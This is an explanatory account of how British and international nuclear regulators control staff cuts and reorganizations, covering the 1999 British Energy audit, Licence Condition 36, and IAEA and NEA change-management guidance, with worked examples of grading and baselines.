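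The Scottish Secretary, Donald Dewar, told Parliament that UKAEA had published an action plan on 30 November 1998 (Hansard, 1998). Nuclear Engineering International reported that UKAEA accepted it needed a "culture change" but stressed that the auditors had judged the site to be under proper control and currently safe. Dewar kept a ban on new commercial reprocessing work there, according to The Independent. By the time of the regulators' final report, UKAEA had done the work needed to close 89 of the 143 recommendations. Many of the others concerned decommissioning and waste, work that Nuclear Engineering International said would take decades.

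Dounreay did not sell power in a competitive market, so electricity liberalization cannot be directly blamed for its troubles. But UKAEA had cut staff, hired contractors and prepared parts of itself for sale, and British Energy was now doing some of the same things at working power stations.

### British Energy, 1999

In 1998 British Energy proposed to merge Nuclear Electric and Scottish Nuclear into a single licensee. Late in the discussions it told NII that commercial obstacles made a single licensee unattractive. It wanted instead to keep both licences but run the two companies with one management and one central technical team, starting on 1 January 1999. NII agreed to a joint board and to merging some functions that did not affect safety. It withheld agreement on the rest until it had audited both companies.

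NII was already uneasy about their work. Some of their recent safety reviews had been poor, and they had failed to deliver promised modifications on time. They would not make long-term commitments in areas such as research, and some of their technical advice was weak. The inspectors had followed up each problem separately, but the problems recurred often enough to suggest a common cause.

A superintending inspector led a core team of ten to Nuclear Electric's headquarters in March 1999 and to Scottish Nuclear's in April. In May the team visited some of the main contractors to see their relationship with the companies from both sides. The inspectors interviewed more than 250 people in confidence and checked what they said against company documents. They examined the results of the staff cuts, whereas in 1997 and 1998 inspectors had mostly examined the procedure for managing them.

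Their final report was filed with the American regulator, the NRC, by Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), a campaign group opposed to the industry. The group was contesting the transfer of the Oyster Creek reactor's licence to a company half owned by British Energy. It also filed a leaked draft of the report, which it thought gave fuller reasons for the findings.

Both companies had based their staff cuts on a forecast of less work. The slogan at Nuclear Electric was "doing less, with less". The work did not fall as expected, but Nuclear Electric let people go anyway and hired contractors to fill the gaps, some of them former employees who had just taken severance pay. The remaining staff then had to supervise the contractors as well as do their own jobs. Scottish Nuclear was more careful and kept people in post until their work had gone, but it badly underestimated how much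 new work would arrive, so its staff were overloaded too.

Neither company knew how overloaded its staff were. Some employees were working long hours without recording them, so the official figures understated the problem. A manager who used those figures to plan the next round of cuts would have underestimated how many people a department needed.

The inspectors had expected each company to have a clear statement of the skills it had to keep. Nuclear Electric had none, so it was cutting staff without knowing when to stop. In several specialized areas it had only one expert left. Scottish Nuclear kept a register of qualified people for each safety-related post, which the inspectors praised. But for some posts the register listed only contractors, and in at least one area it listed nobody.

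Some invented figures show why relying on single experts is risky. Suppose a company has 12 specialties with one expert in each, and each expert has a 10 percent chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that the company loses at least one specialty within the year is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72 percent.

With two experts in each specialty, the company loses a specialty only if both leave. The chance of that is 1 percent for any one specialty and about 11 percent for at least one of the 12. The second expert greatly reduces the chance of a gap, even if the position may look redundant on a list of salaries.

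The procedure for managing change should have prevented such losses. It set conditions, called "enablers", that managers had to meet before releasing someone, but managers at both companies weakened them. A requirement to provide a trained replacement before a person left could become a promise to "provide training", with no date. Managers sometimes signed the forms after the person had left. NII had judged the procedure sound on paper a year or two earlier, and the audit showed that a regulator can learn little from reading a procedure without checking how managers use it.

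Neither company had a policy on when to use contractors, and at Nuclear Electric the inspectors met only one manager who had written anything about being an intelligent customer. The report that Nuclear Information and Resource Service filed includes a simple test of whether a team is an intelligent customer: "could you do the work yourself if the contractor was to disappear?" The inspectors would then ask when the team had last done so.

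They concluded that staffing was only just sufficient in some key safety areas and too low in a few areas. They did not think this threatened the immediate safety of the stations. They also reported that staff at every level were committed to safety, that managers had delayed profitable work to finish safety projects, and that some managers had successfully argued for smaller cuts. Some groups thought the cuts had made them more efficient.

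The report contained 103 recommendations. The most important was that both companies stop their planned staff cuts until they could show that their workload forecasts were reliable and that their procedure for managing change would protect safety. Others were very specific. For instance, Nuclear Electric was to rebuild its own expertise in radiation chemistry and review its decision to abolish the post of company fire safety officer. The companies had four weeks to produce an action plan.

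In January 2000, British Energy told Bier's team that its views were close to NII's and that the media had exaggerated their differences. It had expected less work because Britain had failed to win a contract to build a reactor in Taiwan, the old state-owned generating board was widely thought to have been inefficient, and the company did not expect to modify its older reactors much. But the regular safety reviews of those reactors produced far more follow-up work than the company had planned for, and privatization created new tasks. By then many employees had found other jobs, and the company felt obliged to honour their severance agreements. It said that qualified contractors had covered the shortfall and that staffing at the power stations was essentially the same as before the sale.

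This account is believable, and it also supports NII's criticism, because British Energy had promised staff they could leave without first knowing whether it could spare them. It put further cuts on hold while it studied the problem. As Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure* explains, the companies then had to discuss their plans for carrying out each recommendation with NII, do the work, and submit evidence that they had done it.

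### Sellafield, 1999

The third investigation concerned Sellafield, the large site in north-west England where the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL) reprocessed spent fuel. In the late 1990s BNFL divided the site among several businesses, and NII wrote to the company with concerns about the reorganization and staff cuts.

In the first half of 1999, NII noticed an apparent increase in incidents at Sellafield. It investigated some of them and found that poor control and supervision of operations had contributed significantly, according to an HSE notice. The chief inspector, Laurence Williams, ordered a team inspection of control and supervision, which took place in September at the reprocessing and waste plants.

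HSE published the results in February 2000 and gave BNFL two months to produce a programme of improvements, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (2000). She had also asked BNFL's chairman for a "root and branch" review of the company. According to Greenpeace's *Health and Safety Executive team inspection of the control and supervision* (2000), NII threatened to close the site's operations if safety did not improve within two months. However, Greenpeace was campaigning against Sellafield, and the minister told Parliament only about a deadline for a programme.

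The inspectors made 28 recommendations, and BNFL responded with a three-year plan containing 41 objectives. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NII satisfied with Sellafield*, the company created a single safety management system and appointed a director accountable for safety and operations across the whole site. These changes reversed some effects of dividing the site. NII later confirmed that BNFL had dealt with all 28 recommendations.

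Sellafield's problems probably had other causes besides reorganization. NII audited the site in 1986, a decade before the sale of British Energy, and found confusion over who should sign work forms and a shortage of radiation safety staff. They were completing only 70 to 90 percent of their routine surveys. NII thought managers were coping with short-term problems and neglecting the long term.

Williams told a parliamentary committee that cuts and outsourcing had put pressure on all the nuclear companies. Nuclear Engineering International reported that he saw no significant difference between public and private ones, though British Energy talked more about the financial markets' reaction. Two of the three investigations, those at Dounreay and Sellafield, concerned state-owned bodies. That supports his view, and a rule that applied only to privatized companies would not have covered either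 site.

### How Licence Condition 36 came about

NII added Licence Condition 36 to all nuclear site licences in August 1999, according to the same Nuclear Engineering International report of Williams's evidence. The British Energy audit report is consistent with this date. It counts 35 standard conditions and adds in a footnote that NII introduced another between the end of the audit in May 1999 and the report's publication in January 2000.

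NII officials told Bier's team that the new condition was a response to recent audit findings. The findings at Dounreay and British Energy came early enough to be among these. Dounreay had shown that a licensee could lose control of its site to contractors. At British Energy, inspectors had found two companies cutting staff without a reliable forecast of their work, and one of them, Nuclear Electric, had not defined the skills it had to keep. The Sellafield inspection came a month after the condition took effect, so it cannot have been a cause, although NII's earlier worries about BNFL's reorganization may have contributed.

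The officials also said they wanted to act before a change was made because the effects of staff cuts might take a long time to appear, and a company could find it hard to restore a safety function once highly competent people had left. By January 2000 they had written guidance for assessing proposed cuts, including whether a cut would remove people whose safety roles were still needed.

NII did not try to ban contractors. HSE's *The United Kingdom's National Report on Compliance with the Obligations* (2001), which the government submitted under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, states that contractors had not so far caused major difficulties with licence compliance at power stations. That assessment may be somewhat generous, since British Energy and BNFL contributed to the report. But HSE acknowledged in the report that a licensee can lose expertise by using contractors. HSE wanted a company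 that relied on a contractor for key skills to think as carefully about ending the contract as it would about dismissing its own staff.

### What the condition requires

Accounts from 1999 and 2000 describe the new condition as a control on change. Its current text, in ONR's handbook of licence conditions, has six paragraphs and begins with a broader duty.

Paragraph 1 requires the licensee to provide and maintain "adequate financial and human resources" for safe operation. This applies even when no reorganization is planned, so a company that slowly loses engineers through retirement can breach it.

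Under paragraph 2, the company must have "adequate arrangements" for controlling reorganizations and changes in staffing or money that could affect safety, and it must put them into practice. These arrangements are the company's own written procedure, which it can design to suit itself. The requirement to implement them matters because British Energy's managers had a procedure but did not follow it properly.

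Paragraphs 3 and 4 let ONR require the company to submit all or part of that procedure for approval. Once ONR has approved a part, the company cannot alter it without further approval. For example, if ONR had approved a rule that no expert may leave before a trained replacement is in post, managers could not on their own change the rule to a promise to train a replacement.

Paragraph 5 requires the company's procedure to classify changes by their importance for safety and to include a written justification for each proposed change. The company must send the justification to ONR where appropriate. Most reorganizations therefore do not need the regulator's permission.

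The strongest power is in paragraph 6, which lets ONR order the company to halt a change and not resume it without ONR's consent. In 1999 NII used a recommendation in an audit report to tell British Energy to stop its cuts. The condition gives the regulator a direct legal power to order such a halt, and breaching a licence condition is a criminal offence.

Much of this copies Condition 22, on changes to plant. The main difference is that a mistaken organizational change can be harder to reverse. A company can usually refit an old valve, but it may not be able to rehire an engineer.

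### How ONR inspects it now

ONR's *LC 36*, the current guide for inspectors, applies the condition to the whole company, including its headquarters and technical centres, which made sense after the British Energy audit. Inspectors also look at changes to the board, because new directors may know less about nuclear safety than their predecessors. They do not usually treat replacing one post holder with another as an organizational change, because a separate condition covers individuals' qualifications.

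The guide warns against "salami slicing", in which a company carries out a large change as a series of small ones. Suppose a team of ten engineers loses two people in each of four reorganizations. Each proposal might look minor and receive only a light review, yet only two engineers would remain. Inspectors therefore ask whether the company has considered the combined effect of its changes.

They can work in three stages. First, they find out whether people from the board to the workforce understand the arrangements. They then check whether the company has enough competent people. Counting filled posts is not enough for this, since a person in the post may lack the time or training to do the job. Finally, they sample reorganizations from the company's register and examine how the company graded, justified and carried out each one, and whether it reviewed the result.

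Inspectors pay less attention to a company's finances. They do not routinely examine them, but they watch for indirect signs that money is short, such as delayed maintenance, long-standing vacancies or unfunded safety improvements. If the company cannot explain such signs, inspectors can take the matter further, even where a parent company controls the budget. In 1996, HSE relied on British Energy's assurances on this point.

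Recent inspections show the condition in routine use. Hinkley Point B, in south-west England, is preparing to dismantle its reactors and transfer its site licence. In November 2025 inspectors examined whether it was controlling the change to a "deconstruction organisation". ONR's *Hinkley Point B* reports that the site had a realistic statement of the posts it needed, was managing the risk of losing key skills, and had adequate proposals for the new organization. Its compliance with training requirements still needed work, which the site had begun. The inspectors rated the site Green, ONR's most favourable rating.

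ONR is also still monitoring Dounreay. ONR's *Dounreay* (2024) describes a visit in May 2024 to check whether a new reorganization called "Fit For the Future" was affecting safety. The inspectors gave no rating. ONR's *Dounreay* (2026) reports that two years later they rated the site Green for organizational capability and for its leadership and management of safety. These ratings show that the sites satisfied the inspectors, but not whether the condition has prevented an accident, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without it.

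The Nuclear Regulatory Review of 2025 may change who administers the condition. The government has accepted the review's proposals, and *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, an article from barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, predicts that they will change how site licences are granted and by whom. Licence Condition 36 still applied after the review, and ONR was rating Dounreay against it in June 2026. A different licensing body could keep the 36 standard conditions unchanged or propose new wording.

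## What the international guidance asks of companies and regulators

Britain's inspectors added their licence condition on organizational change in August 1999. Two months later INSAG, the IAEA's group of senior safety experts, recommended a similar approach to the industry worldwide. International bodies kept returning to the idea over the next 17 years, and part of it became a formal IAEA requirement.

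INSAG wrote *Management of Operational Safety in Nuclear Power Plants* (IAEA, 1999), or INSAG-13, mainly for plant managers. Companies already checked engineering changes before making them, and gave the closest, most independent scrutiny to those that could do the most harm. INSAG advised them to check reorganizations in advance too, with an effort that matched the possible effect on safety.

INSAG recognized that reorganizations can help, for instance when shorter lines of communication make it clearer who is responsible for what. But it also warned that workers under economic pressure may break safety rules, even if no manager intends it, because they think they are helping the company save money. It wanted managers to tell staff plainly that this was unacceptable.

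### From advice to requirement

The IAEA's *Managing Change in Nuclear Utilities* (2001) then gave senior managers practical advice based on what companies and regulators in many countries were already doing. Pekka Pyy, an IAEA specialist in management systems, later summarized its process in a set of slides, *Managing and Leading Organizational Change* (2019). In this process, a company identifies the need for a change, evaluates the proposal, plans the change, carries it out, and then monitors the result and learns from it.

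INSAG returned to the subject in the IAEA's *Managing Change in the Nuclear Industry* (INSAG-18, 2003). The 12-page report is written for the directors and senior executives who decide on changes and the senior regulators who hold them to account. It again compares organizational changes to engineering changes. According to Pyy, it concludes that boards remain responsible for safe operation, and that both boards and the regulator must be convinced that safety has had due priority during any major change.

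The focus on boards was a useful addition because boards set targets such as British Energy's 25 percent cut in staff. A plant manager can then carefully assess the loss of each post and still have little say over the total.

A year later, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) published advice for regulators, *Managing and Regulating Organisational Change in Nuclear Installations* (2004). Its main author, Craig Reiersen, worked for NII, the British inspectorate, and specialists from other regulators, including the NRC, helped edit it. The paper recommends that regulators ask each company for a change process with six elements, from a baseline to a final review. This process closely resembles what NII wanted from British Energy, so the paper is weak evidence that other countries had reached the same view independently. It does, however, represent a consensus among specialists from the NEA's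 member countries.

All of these publications were advice. The IAEA's safety standards consist of Safety Fundamentals, Safety Requirements and Safety Guides, and do not include INSAG's reports or IAEA technical documents such as the 2001 guidance. A company could ignore this advice without departing from any international standard.

In 2006, the IAEA issued Safety Requirements for management systems, numbered GS-R-3. The IAEA's *Managing Organizational Change in Nuclear Organizations* (2014) quotes its two paragraphs on organizational change. Paragraph 5.28 requires an organization to evaluate its organizational changes, classify them by their importance to safety, and justify each one. Paragraph 5.29 then requires it to plan, control, communicate, monitor, track and record the change so that safety "is not compromised". A Safety Guide, GS-G-3.1, recommended ways to meet these requirements.

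The 2014 publication is a manual in a series that the IAEA describes as informational. It replaced the 2001 guidance and widened the audience from power companies to managers at all levels in any nuclear facility, and to their regulators. Its main addition was a long discussion of how people react to change, based partly on workshops where countries compared their experience.

In 2016 the IAEA replaced GS-R-3 with new requirements on leadership and management for safety, known as GSR Part 2. Paragraph 4.13, which Pyy reproduces, is shorter than the text it replaced. It requires a management system to identify any changes that could have significant implications for safety, including organizational changes and "the cumulative effects of minor changes", and to ensure that each is analysed appropriately.

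The new wording is stricter in that it covers companies that make a large cut in many small steps, but looser in that the paragraph no longer requires companies to classify and justify every organizational change. A company could perhaps comply without a formal grading scheme, but it would still need some way to separate significant changes from trivial ones. The IAEA had not yet replaced the more detailed Safety Guide in 2019, when Pyy prepared his slides.

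More recent Safety Guides are based on the 2016 requirements. The IAEA prepared seven of them in parallel on running nuclear plants, including *The Operating Organization for Nuclear Power Plants* and SSG-71, which covers modifications. Safety Guides only make recommendations, and even the requirements bind a power company only if its country adopts them. A British company, for example, has to control its reorganizations because of Licence Condition 36, whatever the IAEA publishes.

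### The analogy with engineering changes

All of these publications rely on a comparison between a reorganization and an engineering change. A plant's safety depends on people carrying out certain tasks as well as on its equipment, so a badly planned change to either can leave the plant without something it needs for safety. Companies learned to look for such mistakes before changing equipment, and to look harder where a mistake could do more harm. By this argument, they should do the same before changing posts, teams or contractors.

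British Energy's staff cuts are good evidence that a badly planned reorganization can remove something a plant needs. But the argument also depends on people being able to find the faults in a reorganization by examining it in advance. This is more doubtful, because nobody can test a merged department before the merger the way an engineer can test a new pump before fitting it.

People, unlike equipment, also respond to a change before it happens. Engineers who hear that their department may close start looking for other jobs. The NEA paper notes that staff become anxious while a company is still planning job losses. The IAEA's 2014 manual warns that low morale can lead people to leave, and that many departures amount to a significant unplanned change. If a company plans to cut its engineers from 50 to 40 and five more resign after the announcement, it is left with 35, and the five who resigned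 may well have the skills other employers most want.

The NEA's paper separates planned changes from unplanned ones, such as a resignation or a strike, for which companies are expected to have other arrangements. That separation is sensible for an ordinary resignation, but the five engineers resigned because of the planned change. A company that assessed only the ten posts it meant to cut would have underestimated the risk.

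Workers can also hide a problem by adapting to it, as British Energy's employees did when they worked long hours without recording them. The same adaptability can make a reorganization safer than predicted, at least for a while. An assessor can't easily tell in advance which will happen, or how long people will keep adapting.

Even afterwards, the effects of a reorganization are hard to identify, much harder than those of replacing a single pump. According to the NEA paper, the delayed effects of one change may be mixed up with those of others. If a company merges two departments, alters its shifts and hires a new maintenance contractor within two years, and repeat repairs then increase, nobody can be sure which change was responsible.

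Organizational changes are also harder to undo. The 2014 manual asks companies to prepare countermeasures in case a change fails, but says that returning to the old structure may not be practical. Pyy, who has worked in both risk assessment and management, told his audience that organizational changes cannot be handled as simply as technical ones and that some "may leave permanent scars". He also said, without giving a source, that two out of three organizational changes fail, and he thought very large construction projects failed just as often.

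The 2014 manual's advice on the human side of change draws on general business management books and is uneven. It advises managers to involve staff, which fits INSAG's earlier view that staff can spot new problems as a change proceeds. But the tactics it lists for dealing with "resistance" include threatening critics and giving them a key role in order to neutralize them. It also tells leaders to make clear that the change is not optional.

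These methods are risky in a nuclear plant because the safety assessment depends on staff pointing out faults in the plan. An engineer who objects to losing the second expert in radiation chemistry may be resisting change and still be right. A manager who has learned to treat objections as an obstacle could silence the person best placed to find such a fault.

The manual also recommends job security during a change because it protects safety by keeping experienced people and building trust. Many of the reorganizations that led to the guidance were job cuts, so the companies that most needed this advice could not follow it. Pyy was more candid than the manual: after listing ways for leaders to reassure staff, he said this is sometimes difficult and gave layoffs as an example.

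The analogy therefore supports asking the same questions about a reorganization as about a new pump, but with less confidence in the answers. The assessment is still worth doing, because a company that can't easily reverse a mistake has more reason to look for one in advance. The company also has to keep monitoring after the change, using measures chosen for the particular risk. The NEA's examples include working hours and the share of maintenance jobs done correctly the first time.

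### A safe structure and a safe transition

A company can be unsafe while it moves to a new structure, even if the structure itself is good. In its 1999 report, INSAG therefore asks for two separate assurances when a change could significantly affect safety. The final structure must be fully acceptable, with enough trained people in every area critical to safety and no doubt about who does what. The transition must also be secure, which means that existing experts should stay until others are fully trained and responsibilities must remain clear throughout. If the company departs significantly from its transition plan, it should review the change again.

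A hypothetical example shows why the transition needs its own assessment. Suppose ten engineers each review five safety documents a month, which is just enough for the 50 that arrive. The company buys better software and plans to keep seven of the engineers. Once trained, the seven will review eight documents each, or 56 a month, so the final structure has some spare capacity.

Training takes four months, however, and during that time each of the seven can review only four documents a month. If the other three engineers leave on the first day, the team reviews 28 documents a month and falls behind by 22. After four months the backlog is 88. The trained team can then reduce it by only six a month, so clearing it takes

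88 ÷ 6 ≈ 15 months.

If the three stay until the training ends and keep reviewing five documents each, the team completes 43 a month. The backlog reaches only 28, and the trained team clears it in about five months. Keeping the three costs one year's salary in total. Comparing only the old and new structures would not have shown the difference between these two plans.

INSAG had anticipated this problem and advised companies to consider adding resources for the extra work that a transition creates. The 2014 manual applies the same reasoning to any temporary arrangement, such as a partly trained person filling in for an absent colleague. It recommends that companies manage these arrangements as carefully as permanent changes, because temporary changes have contributed to several catastrophic events.

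There is less agreement on how much safety may dip during a transition. The 2006 Safety Guide, as the manual describes it, accepts no reduction in safety, even for short periods, "without appropriate justification and approval". Pyy left out this exception in his slides and put "(!?)" after the rule. His doubt is understandable, since he also showed a graph in which an organization's effectiveness drops during a change and then recovers. He thought good management could make the drop smaller and shorter but not eliminate it.

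The rule and the graph can both be right if the company protects safety work from the drop. It might postpone an optional project or pay the three engineers to stay. The exception is harder to defend because much depends on who gives the approval. The Safety Guide recommends that preferably one person approve each change, with the endorsement of the managers most affected. Pyy marked this with "(??)". Having a single approver makes it clear who is accountable, but that person may also have a savings target to meet. The guide also advises seeking the endorsement of the company's own safety unit, which offers partial protection.

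### Five stages of decline

INSAG also wanted managers to notice declining safety early, whatever its cause. Its 1999 report described a typical decline in five stages. A reorganization can make several of these stages worse, although INSAG was not writing specifically about reorganizations.

The decline starts with over-confidence. The plant has a good record, outside reviewers have praised it, and its managers become self-satisfied. In the second stage, complacency, minor events begin to occur, and nobody studies them closely enough to see what they mean together. Safety oversight groups begin to weaken, and managers delay or cancel some improvements.

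In the third stage, denial, minor events become more frequent and some significant ones occur, but managers still regard each as an isolated case. They tend to reject their own auditors' findings as invalid. In the fourth stage, danger, a few events occur that could have become severe. Managers and staff now dismiss criticism from the regulator as well, and the people whose job is to raise concerns are often afraid to do so.

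The last stage is collapse, when the problems are obvious to everyone. The regulator has to carry out special investigations, the company usually has to replace the plant's management, and repairing the damage is very expensive. INSAG wanted companies to recognize a decline by the end of the second stage, or early in the third at the latest.

Cost-cutting could speed up this sequence in two ways. First, a good safety record makes it easier to argue that a plant has more staff than it needs, so over-confidence can lead to cuts. Second, internal auditors and safety reviewers produce no electricity, so their posts are tempting to cut, and cutting them leaves fewer people who might notice the minor events of the second stage. British Energy's shutdown figures, for example, did not show that its engineering offices were running short of experts.

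The pattern is easier to recognize in hindsight than at the time, because from outside an over-confident plant looks much like one that is simply good. Both have strong records and favourable reviews. INSAG acknowledged that the early signs are ambiguous and that by the time they are clear it is often too late. It gave no timescale for the stages and no estimate of how many plants recover before reaching the last one.

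INSAG also gave a more practical list of 14 conditions common at plants that had run into serious trouble, including a rising rate of human error, a "good news" culture that keeps top managers unaware of problems, and too little ability to supervise contractors. Even the best plants have a few of these weaknesses, but INSAG's rough rule was that more than a few suggest a significant decline. Inspectors can look for these conditions before an accident happens.

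### When the regulator should step in

A regulator can ask to be told about a reorganization, check how the company handles a sample of its changes, or require approval before a change goes ahead. The NEA paper does not prescribe one option for every country, because the choice depends on the regulator's legal powers, whether it works by giving permissions or by writing detailed rules, the safety concerns, and whether it has suitably qualified staff.

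In its 1999 report, INSAG stated that regulators need, at a minimum, to be fully informed of changes that could significantly affect safety, so that they can assess the changes for themselves, inspect them and intervene if necessary. The 2014 manual recommends that senior officials also meet company executives regularly to discuss long-term plans, so that regulators can learn of a possible cut early, when it may still be only an idea.

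Sampling tests whether a company's procedure works in practice. The NEA advises against examining every proposal, which would take a great deal of time, produce little of value and interfere with the company's management. A sample is more useful if the company has graded its changes well. Suppose a company makes 60 organizational changes in a year and has assessed three of them badly. The chance that an inspector who picks six at random finds at least one of the three is

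1 − (54 × 53 × 52) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 28 percent.

If all three are among the 12 changes that the company graded as most serious, and the inspector picks six of those 12, the chance is

1 − (6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (12 × 11 × 10) ≈ 91 percent.

But if the company wrongly graded the three as minor, an inspector who looks only at changes graded as serious will miss them. Inspectors therefore have to check some of the grades too.

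Regulatory approval makes most sense for the few changes that could do the most harm. The NEA suggests that the company and the regulator agree in advance which changes need the regulator's scrutiny. Other changes, including those that improve safety, can then go ahead without delay. Waiting for the regulator's decision also leaves staff anxious about whether they will keep their jobs, so the NEA advises regulators to give early and clear feedback.

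The main objection to wider use of approval is that the regulator may take over the company's responsibility. The NEA repeatedly warns against this, and against actions that people might merely interpret as taking over. INSAG argued similarly in 1999 that direct control by a regulator could weaken a company's own safety management. If an inspector has to approve every reorganization, managers may focus on satisfying the inspector and stop asking whether the new structure is safe. When something goes wrong, they can say that the regulator agreed to it. The regulator may also be slow to criticize a structure it has approved.

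However, some mistakes cannot be corrected later. The NEA paper also acknowledges that a deficiency may be difficult to correct once staff have left, and suggests that regulators judge proposals in advance where they can. NII officials had given much the same reason for Licence Condition 36. If a regulator defers to a company until its last expert in a subject has gone, the company keeps its responsibility but is less able to carry it out.

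A regulator can stop a change without designing an alternative, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. If a regulator objects that a company has not shown how it will manage without its only expert in radiation chemistry, the company still has to decide whether to keep him, train a successor or drop the plan. The 2014 manual notes that some governments have given regulators the power to halt changes, and advises those regulators to be ready to use it decisively.

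The timing of a regulator's decision matters more than its form. An order to halt British Energy's staff cuts would have been more useful before the company made severance agreements than after. To prevent a loss of expertise, a regulator therefore has to learn about planned cuts before the company tells employees they can leave.

Formal approval also offers limited protection. NII had accepted both the original structure of British Energy's companies and their procedure for managing change, but the companies still cut too many staff. Inspectors found this out partly by interviewing employees. Such interviews are delicate during job cuts because employees may hope that the inspector will take their side. The NEA advises regulators to talk to staff but to stay detached and avoid undermining the company's managers.

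According to the 2014 manual, competition will also put pressure on regulators. Companies will want them to limit their work to matters with a direct and clear effect on workers and the public, while citizens will want proof of adequate oversight. Applied strictly, that limit would exclude many reorganizations, including most losses of specialists at head office.

### Whether regulators have enough staff

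Regulators need enough staff to do this work. The IAEA's *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* treats a fully resourced and technically competent regulator as a fundamental element of nuclear safety. If approving one reorganization takes an inspector two weeks, approving all 60 changes in the earlier example would take 120 weeks, or nearly three inspectors' working time for a year, at a single company. Approving only the five most serious would take ten weeks. A small regulator may therefore have to limit which changes need its approval, whatever its view on responsibility.

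Inspectors also need different skills. Someone who has spent a career checking pumps and pipework may not know how to judge whether a department can lose a layer of management. The NEA paper says organizational change may be a new challenge for regulators as well as companies, and urges regulators to develop their own expertise. It also says that methods for assessing safety culture were only starting to develop in 2004. The 2014 manual repeats the point about expertise and says regulators' interest in how companies are managed was still quite new to many companies.

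American aviation shows what can happen when a regulator shrinks while its industry is changing. The FAA lost inspectors in the early 1980s, just when it had more airlines to inspect, many of them new, so it had less time to learn how each was run.

The British inspectorate, by contrast, grew slightly and prepared for privatization. It also had an easier task than the FAA, with few companies to supervise and no rush of new ones. Its preparation did not prevent British Energy from cutting too many staff, but it had enough people to audit both companies in 1999 and find out what had happened.

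## The change-control procedure, step by step

Change control is meant to help a company find gaps in expertise while it can still alter its plans, whereas an audit like the one at British Energy in 1999 finds them after the experts have left. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) recommends a procedure with six elements: a baseline, a statement of the proposed change, categorization, assessment and review, an implementation programme with indicators, and a review afterwards.

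Most of the practical detail comes from Britain, where every nuclear site licence requires such a procedure. The companies' manual is the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), which an industry working group wrote with ONR's participation. Inspectors use ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) and *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025). ONR tells them to accept arrangements consistent with the companies' manual as sufficient for compliance, though this instruction refers to an earlier edition. The companies have therefore helped to write the standard they must meet, though they admit in the manual that managers often ignore that standard.

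The six steps below all use the same invented example. A plant has three engineers qualified to judge whether its buildings, pipes and equipment would withstand an earthquake, and it needs at least two. The engineering director proposes a reorganization that removes one of the three posts. Separately, the personnel department opens an early-retirement scheme, and another of the three engineers applies. The company would not replace her. Either change alone would leave two engineers, but both together would leave one.

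### The baseline

To set a baseline, the company lists the activities that could affect safety, now or years later, and works out which posts, which skills and how many people they require. ONR wants the list to continue down the organization until the work no longer affects safety, so it covers maintenance technicians and head-office staff who write safety cases as well as managers. One person may hold several roles, but the company has to show that they have time for all of them and do not oversee their own work.

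The number of people depends on how much of their time is really available. Suppose the seismic work takes 240 days a year. An engineer is paid for 250 days, but leave, training and sickness take 50 of them and other duties take 40, which leaves 160. The plant needs

240 ÷ 160 = 1.5 engineers,

or two in practice. A planner who counted all 250 days would conclude that one was enough. British companies make this correction with a "utilisation factor", the share of a person's time that is available for the job.

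The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum wants the baseline to describe a "fully capable organisation", one with enough people for normal operation and foreseeable events. This is more than the smallest crew that could shut the plant down safely. A plant may have to run with that smallest crew in an emergency, but it cannot do so for long.

The company records the number of people it has next to the number it needs. The seismic entry reads "two required, three in post". If the number in post falls below the number required, ONR expects the company to have a temporary remedy and a credible plan to fill the gap.

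The baseline should also show where the company is vulnerable, especially where a technical skill depends on one person. The Forum gives a sample table that grades posts red, amber or green. The company must act immediately if a safety manager is about to retire with no successor, but doesn't need to act if a principal engineer's successor is trained and ready. To reduce these risks, a company can train a second person, make two posts interchangeable, or employ more people in a scarce specialty than the workload requires. Some British nuclear companies are jointly training specialists in criticality safety, the prevention of accidental nuclear chain reactions. Others record interviews with departing experts, although a short notice period may not leave enough time.

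A company's board is accountable for having enough competent staff. A senior executive answers for the baseline, a trained specialist maintains it, and line managers answer for the accuracy of their entries. ONR expects a review at least once a year, even if little has changed. The baseline is a reference point for judging later changes, but it can't serve that purpose if the company has merely copied its organization chart or let the entries go out of date.

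### The statement of the proposed change

The person proposing a change writes a statement of what it is, why the company needs it and what it should achieve. The statement also names the people who will manage, assess and approve the change. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum says companies sometimes settle on a solution before working out what problem they want to solve. It therefore suggests asking whether a reorganization is the only answer and what would happen if the company left things alone. The statement should also list the baseline roles affected and any other changes that might interact with this one.

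A senior manager sponsors the change from start to finish, and a coordinator enters it in a register of all the company's organizational changes. The entry includes a provisional grade, which determines how much work the proposal needs.

Deciding what counts as a change can be difficult. The 2014 IAEA manual uses the term mainly for organization-wide changes such as mergers, rather than the addition of one person, although its process can handle changes of any size. ONR assumes that any change to a post could affect safety unless the company can show otherwise. A like-for-like replacement is exempt, but not if a contractor replaces an employee. Temporary changes need an end date and a plan for what happens then.

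ONR's broad definition suits the seismic example, in which each change concerns a single engineer. The engineering director would probably write a statement, because he is redrawing an organization chart. The personnel department might not, because it sees early retirement as an offer to individual employees and does not know who will accept. But a retirement without a replacement leaves one fewer person to do the work, just as a reorganization does. The department could solve this by listing in advance the specialties from which nobody may leave without an assessment.

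Companies often restrict access to these documents until they have consulted the staff, so the director and the personnel department may not know of each other's plans. The coordinator may be the only person who can see both entries.

### Why possible harm determines the grade

The category of a proposed change determines how closely the company and the regulator will examine it. The person proposing the change suggests a category, and someone qualified and independent of the change confirms it. ONR's example uses four categories.

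| Category | Harm if the change goes wrong | Examples | ONR's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major, possibly on and off the site | Sale or merger of the licensee; large-scale outsourcing of a safety function | Must agree before the change proceeds |
| 2 | Significant, for much or all of a site | Change to a whole department or to shift patterns; significant cut in a team with a safety role | Receives at least 20 working days' notice and can require its agreement |
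| 3 | Minor, for one plant or department | Small cut in the size of a team | Can sample the register and call in a proposal |
| 4 | Negligible or none | Staff leaving when a project ends | Can sample the register and call in a proposal |

The grade reflects the harm that could follow if the company planned or carried out the change badly. The precautions the company intends to take don't affect the grade, because the grade determines who checks them. Suppose a manager proposes to outsource all seismic work and promises to train a team to supervise the contractor. If the promise lowered the grade, the proposal would receive a lighter review, and the reviewers might never ask whether the training was realistic.

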